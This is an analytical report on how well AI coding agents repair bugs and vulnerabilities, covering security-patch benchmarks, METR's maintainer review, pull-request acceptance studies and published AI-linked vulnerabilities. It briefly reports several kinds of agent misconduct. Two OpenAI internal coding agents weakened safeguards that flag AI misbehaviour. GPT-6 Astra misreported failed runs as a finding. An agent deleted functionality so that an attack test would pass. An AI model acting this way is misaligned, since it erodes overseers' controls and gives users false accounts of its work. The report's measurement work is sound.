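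The number of patches also makes the result look more precise than it is, because they all concern the same six flaws. Replacing one flaw that agents never repaired with one they always repaired would raise the average by about 17 points. The study is good evidence that agents can fail often on complicated flaws, but 26% is a poor estimate of how often they would repair a different one.

Programmers did not attempt the same repairs. *SoK* cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% leaving part of the flaw in place and 5% adding a new one. That rate is far below FLAWED's 74%, but it wasn't measured on these six flaws. The kernel maintainers' first attempt to fix Copy Fail suggests that experienced people also get such repairs wrong.

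### Blocking the attack and passing stricter tests

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared two kinds of test on 112 old security-related bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. One kind replays the attack, and the other is the test that the project's developers added with their fix.

One bug was in PHP's "range" function, which lists the values between two limits and crashed on certain mixtures of types. A patch can stop the crash by rejecting these mixtures, but PHP is supposed to accept some of them, such as the number 9.9 and the text "0", and convert the text to a number. This patch passes the attack test and PHP's older tests but fails the developers' new test.

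Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from 213 flaws in C and C++ projects. They chose cases where the right place for the repair doesn't appear in the crash report, as in mruby. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that an agent couldn't simply reproduce a fix it remembered. Their stricter check has two parts:

- **Security:** The patch must withstand variations of the original attack, which they produced by fuzzing (generating large numbers of altered inputs automatically).
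- **Behaviour:** On harmless inputs, the patched program must give the same output as a reference repair, without new memory errors. It must also pass the project's tests.

The last column shows how many of the patches that blocked the attack failed the stricter tests:

| Study | Agent | Blocks the attack | Passes the stricter tests | Blocks the attack but fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 in OpenCode | 77.7% | 43.8% | 44% |
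| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenCode | 90.2% | 60.7% | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39% |

In both benchmarks, many bad repairs pass when an attack test is the only check. The similar scores of about 60% are partly a coincidence, because PatchBench used newer models on tasks chosen to be difficult.

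On PatchBench, 207 of Codex's patches blocked the original attack. Of these, 33 failed against variations of the attack and another 48 failed the checks on behaviour, which left 126. In about half of the 81 failures, the patch added a small check near the crash, such as a length limit, that covered only some of the ways to reach the flaw. Other agents made cruder repairs. In the network-analysis library nDPI, an agent called Buttercup prevented a memory error by deleting the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.

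Strict tests can also reject good repairs. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, giovannigatti (2026) corrected five tests that rejected valid fixes, which raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. The developers' tests used by Le and colleagues could have the same fault. It is less likely in PatchBench, since Shen and colleagues reviewed the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and concluded that none had properly fixed the vulnerability.

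A patch that passes is much more likely to be correct when the tests are good. *Vul4Py* (2026) pairs attack tests with functional tests for 100 vulnerabilities in Python projects. OpenHands passed both on 43 tasks, and a manual check confirmed 41 of those patches. On PatchBench, 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed. Passing patches were wrong more often in an earlier result that Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* uses as a baseline. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of 63 flaws from an automated security contest, but about 38% of the patches that passed the automated checks were wrong. Those checks replayed the known crash and ran tests, but didn't compare the program's output with that of a correct repair.

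### What raised success

Correct guidance about the flaw helped models fix it, but incorrect guidance lowered the fix rate by more than correct guidance raised it. In the FLAWED results that Underhill reports, the models fixed the vulnerability 50.4% of the time without guidance, 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. They often followed bad advice even when their own test runs contradicted it, so a maintainer who is only guessing at the cause should probably leave the guess out.

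Those figures seem to include repairs that changed other behaviour. 1Password reports a clean repair rate of 31% when agents were given carefully checked information and 15% when the information was wrong. The 15% may belong to the broader measure, in which case the clean repair rate with wrong information would be even lower. More detailed prompts raised the broader fix rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

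Other kinds of help mainly made agents better at blocking the attack. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 with and without two kinds of help:

| Help given | Tasks | Attack blocked | Developers' test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build and test the software (C and C++) | 25 | 18 without, 23 with | 7 without, 9 with |
| The attack as readable code (Go) | 62 | 43 without, 59 with | 26 without, 30 with |

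In the Go projects, seeing the attack helped the agent block it in 16 more cases, but only four more patches passed the developers' tests. In the C and C++ projects, where the attack was an unreadable data file, seeing it made no difference to either result. Switching from Sonnet 4.0 to the newer Opus 4.7 helped more, with patches passing the developers' tests in 19 more of the 112 cases.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only slightly increased the share of PatchBench tasks Codex solved, from 59.2% to 61.5%. Specialized repair systems did worse than general coding agents. Buttercup and RoboDuck, two finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, solved 42.7% and 29.6% of the tasks with the same GPT-5.6 Sol model that Codex used. Shen and colleagues blame the systems' restrictive designs. For example, Buttercup sometimes produced no patch because its search tool failed to find the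 relevant code.

Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them instead of only inspecting them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers. While a flaw is still open, a project has no reference repair to compare a patch with, so Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the program's output before and after the patch on harmless inputs. This would catch many of the unwanted changes that an attack test misses. But a correct repair sometimes has to change the output too, as in mruby, so someone who knows the software still has to judge the differences.

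## Would the project's maintainers merge the patch?

Maintainers often wouldn't merge an agent's patch, even if it passed the tests. In one review, maintainers judged patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, without being told who wrote them. They would have merged about 39% of the agents' patches and 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of the human ones. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the review with newer models.

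### What the maintainers reviewed

METR published the review in March 2026. It paid four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to examine patches for 95 of the 500 issues in Verified. The agents' patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The other 31 seem to be the failed patches that METR used to check whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference patches for the 95 issues, or about half. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

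Maintainers reviewed each patch as a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the fix. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to mergeable. They often saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This exception favoured the agents. METR also removed leftover debugging files from the patches. The projects' automated checks don't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests.

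### How METR adjusted for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, or about 32 of the 47. They rarely thought the others were far from mergeable, and rated the average reference patch as 90% of the way there. Reviewers can disagree about the final details, and a project's standards may have changed since the original merge.

METR therefore treats 68% as the standard and reports every merge rate as a share of it:

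Adjusted merge rate = share of the agent's patches accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. The adjustment doesn't change test scores, because every reference patch passes the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 points higher than the adjusted merge rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted one. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *t* is the average test score and *m* the unadjusted merge rate:

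- *t* − *m* = 34.9
- *t* − *m* ÷ 0.68 = 24.2

The solution is *m* ≈ 23% and *t* ≈ 58%:

| | Agents' patches | Reference patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% | 68% |
| Adjusted merge rate | 33% | 100% |

METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. The averages imply that they would not merge 42% after the adjustment and 61% before it.

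The size of the gap is uncertain because the adjustment depends on only 47 human patches. If the maintainers had reviewed many more, their acceptance rate for human patches could have been anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The gap would then be between 16 and 29 points.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx to 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the variation may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects.

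METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, which probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were. The counts described earlier suggest that between a sixth and a third of the failed patches were correct. If maintainers would have merged those correct patches as often as the ones that passed, the gap would shrink by about 4 to 8 points.

The adjustment also assumes that the maintainers were equally strict with agents and people. They may have recognized some human patches from the project's history, or guessed from the style which patches an AI had written. The original contributors could also revise the reference patches after a review, whereas the agents submitted a first attempt. The study therefore doesn't show that agents write worse first drafts than people. METR suggests that a future study compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch,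 including revisions.

### Why maintainers reject patches that pass

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

The reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Maintainers would have merged far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more core faults in the newer model's patches that had passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 had a similar merge rate to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

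Simon Ritter of Azul, a Java company, commented on these results in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). He notes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and thinks many of their objections to code quality are a matter of opinion.

The second point is partly right, since the maintainers also rejected a third of the human patches. But the adjustment is meant to remove that much disagreement, and a large gap remains. The first point may reflect the review more than the patches, because the maintainers had no automated checks and had to notice any breakage by reading the code. Wang and colleagues generated and ran additional tests, and found that half of the patches they judged definitely wrong had broken something else.

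Some quality problems have practical consequences later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ program. The task was to create a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error, and to use it for every warning in the program.

When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function only for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. Users see the same text either way. But if the project later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file. A test of the current output can't detect this, so the task separately requires the whole message to go through the function, and a patch that doesn't meet this requirement scores zero.

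One could also call this an incomplete fix, because the instructions required the function to replace every warning message. Researchers who count reasons for rejection have to choose between the two labels, though a maintainer can reject the patch without doing so.

### Larger tasks, and the tests agents leave out

Before this study, METR had reviewed agents' work on larger tasks in its *Research Update* (2025), which used 18 issues from two open-source projects, 15 of them from the JavaScript library stdlib-js. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and their patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

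Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own researchers then examined 15 of its patches, and none was ready to merge. Every patch had at least three of the five kinds of problem they looked for:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
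| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The most common problem among the passing patches was a lack of tests. METR told the maintainers to ignore this problem in the later study, in 2026, so merge rates in that study would probably have been lower under the projects' normal rules. However, the agents might have written better tests if asked.

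One stdlib-js issue requested a function that cuts text by visible characters. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several, and ordinary slicing can split it. The agent's main code appears to give the same results as the human version. But it needs an extra helper function, and it checks whether the character count is zero just after adding one to it, so the check can never succeed. The check does no harm when the program runs, but the next programmer has to work out what it is for.

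METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make the passing patches mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the original tasks. It calls these estimates very rough. If they are about right, a patch that no maintainer would merge as it stands could still save time.

The earlier study found no mergeable patches, but only four of its patches had passed the tests. If maintainers would merge 39% of test-passing patches, as in the later study, a random group of four would contain no mergeable ones about one time in seven. Patches for the larger tasks may well be harder to get merged, but four patches are too few to show that.

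### Do merge rates improve with newer models?

In METR's 2026 data, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. Together with the unadjusted difference of 15.5 points, this implies that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18.

METR considers this weak evidence. The standard error of the 9.6-point difference is 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the estimated trend was reversed, with merge rates rising faster than test scores, though that estimate is noisy too.

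A blogger who reanalysed the same data doubts that merge rates rose at all. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* compares three descriptions of the rates: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. The blogger hid one model at a time, fitted each description to the other four, and used a form of squared error to measure how well it predicted the hidden one. The flat line had the lowest error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the rising line (0.0129). The blogger concludes that the models' programming ability had not improved for more than a year.

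That conclusion is too strong for five data points. The square roots of the scores suggest that the flat line was typically off by about 10 percentage points and the rising line by about 11, a small difference. The flat line also scored better than the step, even though METR saw a large increase between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With so few models, a fit with fewer parameters can score better because leaving out one model changes it less. In *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), the Entropic Thoughts newsletter that announced the analysis, the author admits to a habit of calling any doubtful upward trend "no trend".

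A merge rate can also stay flat while the patches improve. An agent that used to fail the tests may now write working code in a style the project doesn't accept. The maintainer still rejects the patch, even though it is much closer to being useful.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which the model succeeds half the time:

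| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are unstable because most tasks in Verified would take a person less than an hour, and many estimates lie near or beyond the edge of the data. The large difference between the last two columns is more reliable than the change from one model to the next.

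The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports METR researcher Joel Becker's argument that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. At that pace, a model's time horizon by the maintainers' standard would rise from 8 to 50 minutes in about 8 to 16 months. But this estimate assumes that agents improve as fast by the maintainers' standard as they do on tests, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether they do.

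### How newer models score on maintainers' criteria

The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from benchmarks meant to define a maintainer's standards in advance. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built one called FrontierCode by having more than 20 open-source developers create tasks from projects they maintain. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task and decided which faults should block a merge.

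Lu and colleagues describe several checks that ordinary benchmarks lack. One runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Another limits the size of a patch and which files it may change. A language model judges readability and style. It can also adapt the hidden tests to a solution that uses different names, so fewer correct solutions should be marked as failures.

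In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and more blocking criteria. Some of these require an agent to look beyond the instructions. If a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, for example, the agent has to fix both. Newer models did worse on this version than on the previous one:

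| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that clears every blocking criterion can still lose points for smaller faults. If such a patch always scores at least 70%, as in the version that Artificial Analysis uses, Claude Opus 5.5 cleared all the blocking criteria in between 46% and 65% of its attempts.

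FrontierCode also has no equivalent of METR's 68%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding mistakes in the originals. Some patches that maintainers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark. A maintainer who spends a week listing everything that could be wrong with a patch may also apply a stricter standard than they do to everyday pull requests.

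*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) takes a similar approach with 100 tasks written by practising engineers, who also specified faults that should rule out a merge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead here too, with 67.3% and 63.7%. These scores are higher than those on FrontierCode 2.0, but ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit for unfinished work. Models earned full credit much less often, and on the 80 of these tasks that Pigott selected for their difficulty, none of the seven models did so in all five attempts.

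## What is known from agents at work in real projects?

Open-source projects merge most of the pull requests that agents submit, though studies that compare these with human pull requests find that projects merge a larger share of the human ones. There is much less evidence about what happens after the merge. The public records consist mainly of acceptance rates, warnings from security tools and a count of published vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code. None of them shows how often a merged patch turns out to be wrong or insecure.

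### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) identifies these pull requests by traces that the agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches (separate lines of development) whose names begin with the agent's name. Devin submits from its own account, and Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author.

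The first version of the AIDev dataset had 456,535 pull requests, and the current version, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), has 932,791. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 GitHub stars (user bookmarks). According to *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), this filter removes abandoned and single-author projects. It also removes about 96% of the pull requests, so most studies' results describe agents in fairly popular open-source projects.

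The search can't find pull requests that carry no sign of an agent. If a developer deletes Claude's co-author line, the pull request looks human-written and may end up in the comparison group. Missing labels may partly explain why the first version included only 1,509 pull requests from Claude Code, against 411,621 from Codex.

The data are also older than the studies' dates suggest. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the curated subset. Its records for Devin begin in December 2024 and cover 32 weeks, and its records for Cursor run from May to August 2025. Acceptance rates from this subset therefore provide no evidence about Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

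### How often projects merge them

Maintainers merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed agent pull requests (61%) in projects with at least 500 stars, according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026).

Claude Code did better in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), where projects accepted 83.8% of its pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. This is one of the fairer comparisons because, as *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes, both groups came from the same developers and projects. It still doesn't measure the agent on its own, because those developers decided which jobs to give Claude and could correct its code before anyone else saw it. Projects merged most pull requests in both groups as first submitted, and when developers revised them, the amount of revision was similar.

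Acceptance rates for a single agent can differ widely between studies. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a rate of 45% for Copilot, while *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports 68.0%, although both use AIDev. One possible reason is that the studies treat open pull requests differently. Suppose an agent submits 100 pull requests, of which the project merges 45, rejects 21 and leaves 34 open. The agent's acceptance rate is 45% if the open pull requests are counted and 68% if they are excluded.

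Differences between agents are hard to interpret. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* found that only Codex had acceptance rates above 80% for both new features and bug fixes. Overall rates were 67% for Cursor and 66% for Claude. But different people used these agents, in different projects and months. The type of task also matters, since projects accepted documentation more readily than features or fixes. An agent that mostly writes documentation could therefore have a higher acceptance rate than one that writes better code.

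*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, helps explain the gap between agents and people. It compared their pull requests in the same projects and recorded whether someone other than the author had approved each one. The last row below follows from the other three:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Another person approves the pull request | 35% | 53% |
| Merged if approved | 95% | 96% |
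| Merged if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

More than half of the 39-point gap in merge rates comes from pull requests that nobody else approved. When a human pull request of this kind was merged, its author had merged it 88% of the time. Trusted contributors can often merge their own work, while an agent usually needs someone else to do it. If projects had merged unapproved human work as rarely as unapproved agent work, the human merge rate would have been about 57%.

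Even the difference in approvals may come mostly from one project, crewAI, where other people approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones. These seem to belong to a larger sample of 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests. If the approval rates in the table describe that sample, the rates outside crewAI were nearly equal, at about 44% for agents and 45% for people. A low overall acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that maintainers everywhere think less of agents' code.

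### What a merge or a rejection means

The acceptance studies usually count a pull request as rejected if someone closes it without merging it, whatever the reason. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes a study in which people labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they were duplicates, or their builds or tests failed. Of these reasons, only failing builds and tests necessarily point to a problem with the code. In another study, a language model classified the rejections that had review comments, and the most common reason it found was that the code didn't work. Those rejections are probably a better guide to what maintainers dislike, because reviewers had responded to them, but they leave out the patches that everyone ignored.

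METR's maintainers judged every patch they received, but live projects may merge patches with very little judgment. Li, Zhang and Hassan found that projects reviewed and merged Codex's pull requests faster than human ones, and they worry that the reviews were less thorough. The reviewer may also be automated, as *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopted coding agents.

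Acceptance data also don't show whether a patch causes problems after it is merged. If a project merges a patch on Monday, discovers on Thursday that it corrupts saved files, and reverts it on Friday, the patch still counts as a success. To calculate the rate of later problems, researchers would have to follow merged patches by agents and people for the same length of time and trace each later repair to the change that made it necessary. Patel and colleagues paired pull requests in this way, but they started from known defects, so the pairs can't show how common such defects are.

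People also discard much of an agent's work before it becomes a pull request. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real users' sessions with coding agents, found that only about 60% of the agents' output survived into commits. Users usually had to inspect the output to find errors, because the agents rarely said they were unsure and asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Acceptance rates therefore cover only work that users have already screened, and some users screen more strictly than others.

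That filter seems weak for much of the code. In 41% of cases in *SWE-chat*, agents wrote more than 99% of what the user committed.

### Security warnings in live code

The same study ran Semgrep on real users' commits. "Vibe-coded" commits, which agents wrote almost entirely, introduced suspected vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written only by people, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. The jointly written commits therefore had about 1.2 times the human-only rate.

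Human involvement may remove most of the risk, but people probably also write more of the code themselves when the task is delicate or when they know the subject well. A beginner who leaves a whole website to an agent differs from an experienced programmer in expertise as well as in how much code they write. The ratio of Semgrep warnings also may not match the ratio of actual vulnerabilities.

Most agent pull requests in AIDev seem to leave security much as it was. *The Quiet Contributions*, which studied pull requests that drew no discussion, found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A patch that removes one flaw and adds another counts as no net change. For every agent except Claude, the type of weakness that patches most often introduced was also the type they most often fixed, at nearly the same rate. This may be because agents moved flawed code, which a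 tool could count as both a fix and a new flaw. A pull request's effect on security made no difference to whether projects accepted it.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 AI-generated ones, or about 2%. Even these introduced recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws, path traversal and inefficient text-matching patterns, which can let an attacker stall a program with a crafted input. Many pull requests that affect security never mention it, so the 2% does not measure how much programming work affects security.

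### Who put the secrets there?

*Trust but Verify?*, by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala of the University of Texas at San Antonio, examines AIDev changes to build settings, server configuration, shell scripts and files that may hold credentials, where a mistake could be especially dangerous. Two language models searched the added lines for "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk, and the researchers counted a smell if either model reported it.

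Sakib and colleagues flagged 1,563 of 4,022 pull requests, or 38.9%. This is much higher than any rate of confirmed vulnerabilities in the SWE-bench study, but it measures something else. About 82% of the smells concerned the software supply chain, meaning the outside packages and tools that a project relies on. A typical example is a build script that installs the newest version of a package instead of a fixed one. This is a bad habit, but it harms the project only if an attacker takes over the package, in which case the next build will run the attacker's code. Sakib and colleagues also give no rate for human pull requests, and people write such scripts too.

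The models' labels were fairly reliable. In a check of 376 changes against human labels, about 91% of the flags were correct, and the models found about 78% of the smells. But a correctly labelled smell can still be harmless, as the results for secrets show.

A secret is something like a password or access key, which a program needs but the public shouldn't see. Of 272 labelled secrets, 74 (27.2%) were genuine, live credentials. People had introduced about 50 of the genuine ones (67.6%) and agents about 24 (32.4%). People can introduce secrets into an agent's pull request by adding their own commits to it.

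The 24 secrets from agents amount to about six per 1,000 pull requests, in a sample chosen for its risky files. The split between agents and people shows that researchers can't blame an agent for everything in a pull request that carries its name. Concluding that agents are more careful than people would also require knowing how many risky lines each had written.

Reviewers and security bots missed 60 of the 74 genuine secrets before the code was merged, according to the researchers. All 14 warnings came from automated tools, such as Qodo and GitHub Advanced Security. But their chart labels the other 60 "silently removed", so someone may have noticed some of them and deleted them without comment. Deleting a key wouldn't fully solve the problem, because anyone could have copied it while it was public.

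### Success rates inside organizations

Open-source records don't include the work that companies do in private. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how the company's own researchers use agents. OpenAI sells coding agents and made these estimates itself, so it has an interest in the result.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished a larger share of tasks without human help in October than in March. The share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

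Only some of these research tasks consist of writing code. Between August and mid-October, the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers. The 25% is more relevant here, because monitoring a training run is quite different from changing a program. But inference and serving code has to be fast and work across many machines, which may make it harder to write than an ordinary bug fix.

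OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If an agent always finishes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 5% to about 43% would raise its overall rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agent. A change in delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the shift would have to be so large and because newer models also do better on fixed benchmarks, but a smaller shift could explain part of it.

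The measure has other limits. The Rundown AI says the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out uncertain outcomes, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's researchers still complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task under human supervision. This figure is a share of the work rather than a success rate, and it is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

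Epoch AI, which doesn't sell coding agents, tested six models on tasks its own staff do and applied a stricter standard, the one it expects of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met it. The tasks cover research, writing and design as well as programming, so the result isn't a failure rate for code.

In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one pilot experiment, the program ran, but GPT-6 Astra had set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then wrongly reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

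Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than the staff's work as a whole, so the finding that "none met the standard" doesn't rule out agents replacing part of that work.

The closest figure to a resolve rate for private business software comes from Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), a small benchmark of ten tasks from companies' production code, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8%. If the 640 scored runs were spread evenly over the eight configurations and ten tasks, each configuration had 80 attempts, and Fable succeeded in about 31. With only ten tasks, one unusual company could change the result noticeably. The agents were also working in a test, without the colleagues and later reviews that a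 company would have.

### Published vulnerabilities linked to agents

Some insecure code from agents has reached released software. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. The lab had found 78 between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. It warns that the list may contain errors, and the recent entries list GPT-5.4 as the verifier.

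One entry concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent program that people can control through chat services. An owner can restrict access to a list of approved users, identified by ID. The vulnerable code also matched display names, which users can change, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved ID. In another OpenClaw flaw, an empty list of approved users let everyone in. A test that tried only approved users would pass in both cases.

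The severity of a flaw also matters. The Radar links Devin to a medium-severity flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library. An attacker could use the flaw to compromise secret keys, but only with physical access to certain small devices and a way to cause faults in their processors.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. This doesn't show that agents' code became less secure, because developers may have used agents more or researchers may have searched more closely. Attention to a single program can also raise the total; five of the ten latest entries on the Radar's page in March came from OpenClaw.

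A rate would need a denominator, such as the number of AI-written changes that reached released software. The lab scanned 46,831 security advisories, but dividing the 78 cases by that number gives only the share of advisories with detectable AI involvement. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, called the count, then 74, a lower bound and not a ratio, because the lab couldn't tell whether AI had contributed to the other cases.

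The detected total may leave out many cases. OpenClaw, for example, had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI were gone. Zhao's rough guess, extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw, is that the real total is five to ten times the detected one, or about 400 to 800 vulnerabilities.

The labelling problem also distorts comparisons between tools. Eight of the ten latest entries involved Claude Code and two involved Devin, both of which leave clear marks on their work. A tool that leaves no marks could cause just as many vulnerabilities without appearing on the list.

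### Outages and other incidents

It is harder to show that an agent caused an outage or a breach than to find a flaw in the code it wrote. Investigators need a record that the agent made a specific change and evidence that the change caused the failure. A company may have both and keep them private. If an employee approved the change, or gave the agent access it didn't need, the agent was only part of the cause.

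EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI systems. The incident was not an outage or a breach, but it shows that agents with access to a company's internal systems can damage its protections. The report doesn't include the number of similar tasks that agents completed without harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

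### Which professional rates are still missing

The available rates for professional work mostly measure whether someone accepted an agent's output or a company judged a task complete. They come from popular open-source projects in 2025 and a few AI organizations in 2026, which aren't typical of a bank or a hospital. They don't include general rates at which merged agent patches add a vulnerability, cause an outage, or later need repair.

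*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes a CVE-like reporting system that would link flaws to model versions and types of request instead of to individual software packages. Researchers could then look for the same mistake in other projects, even after developers had edited the code.

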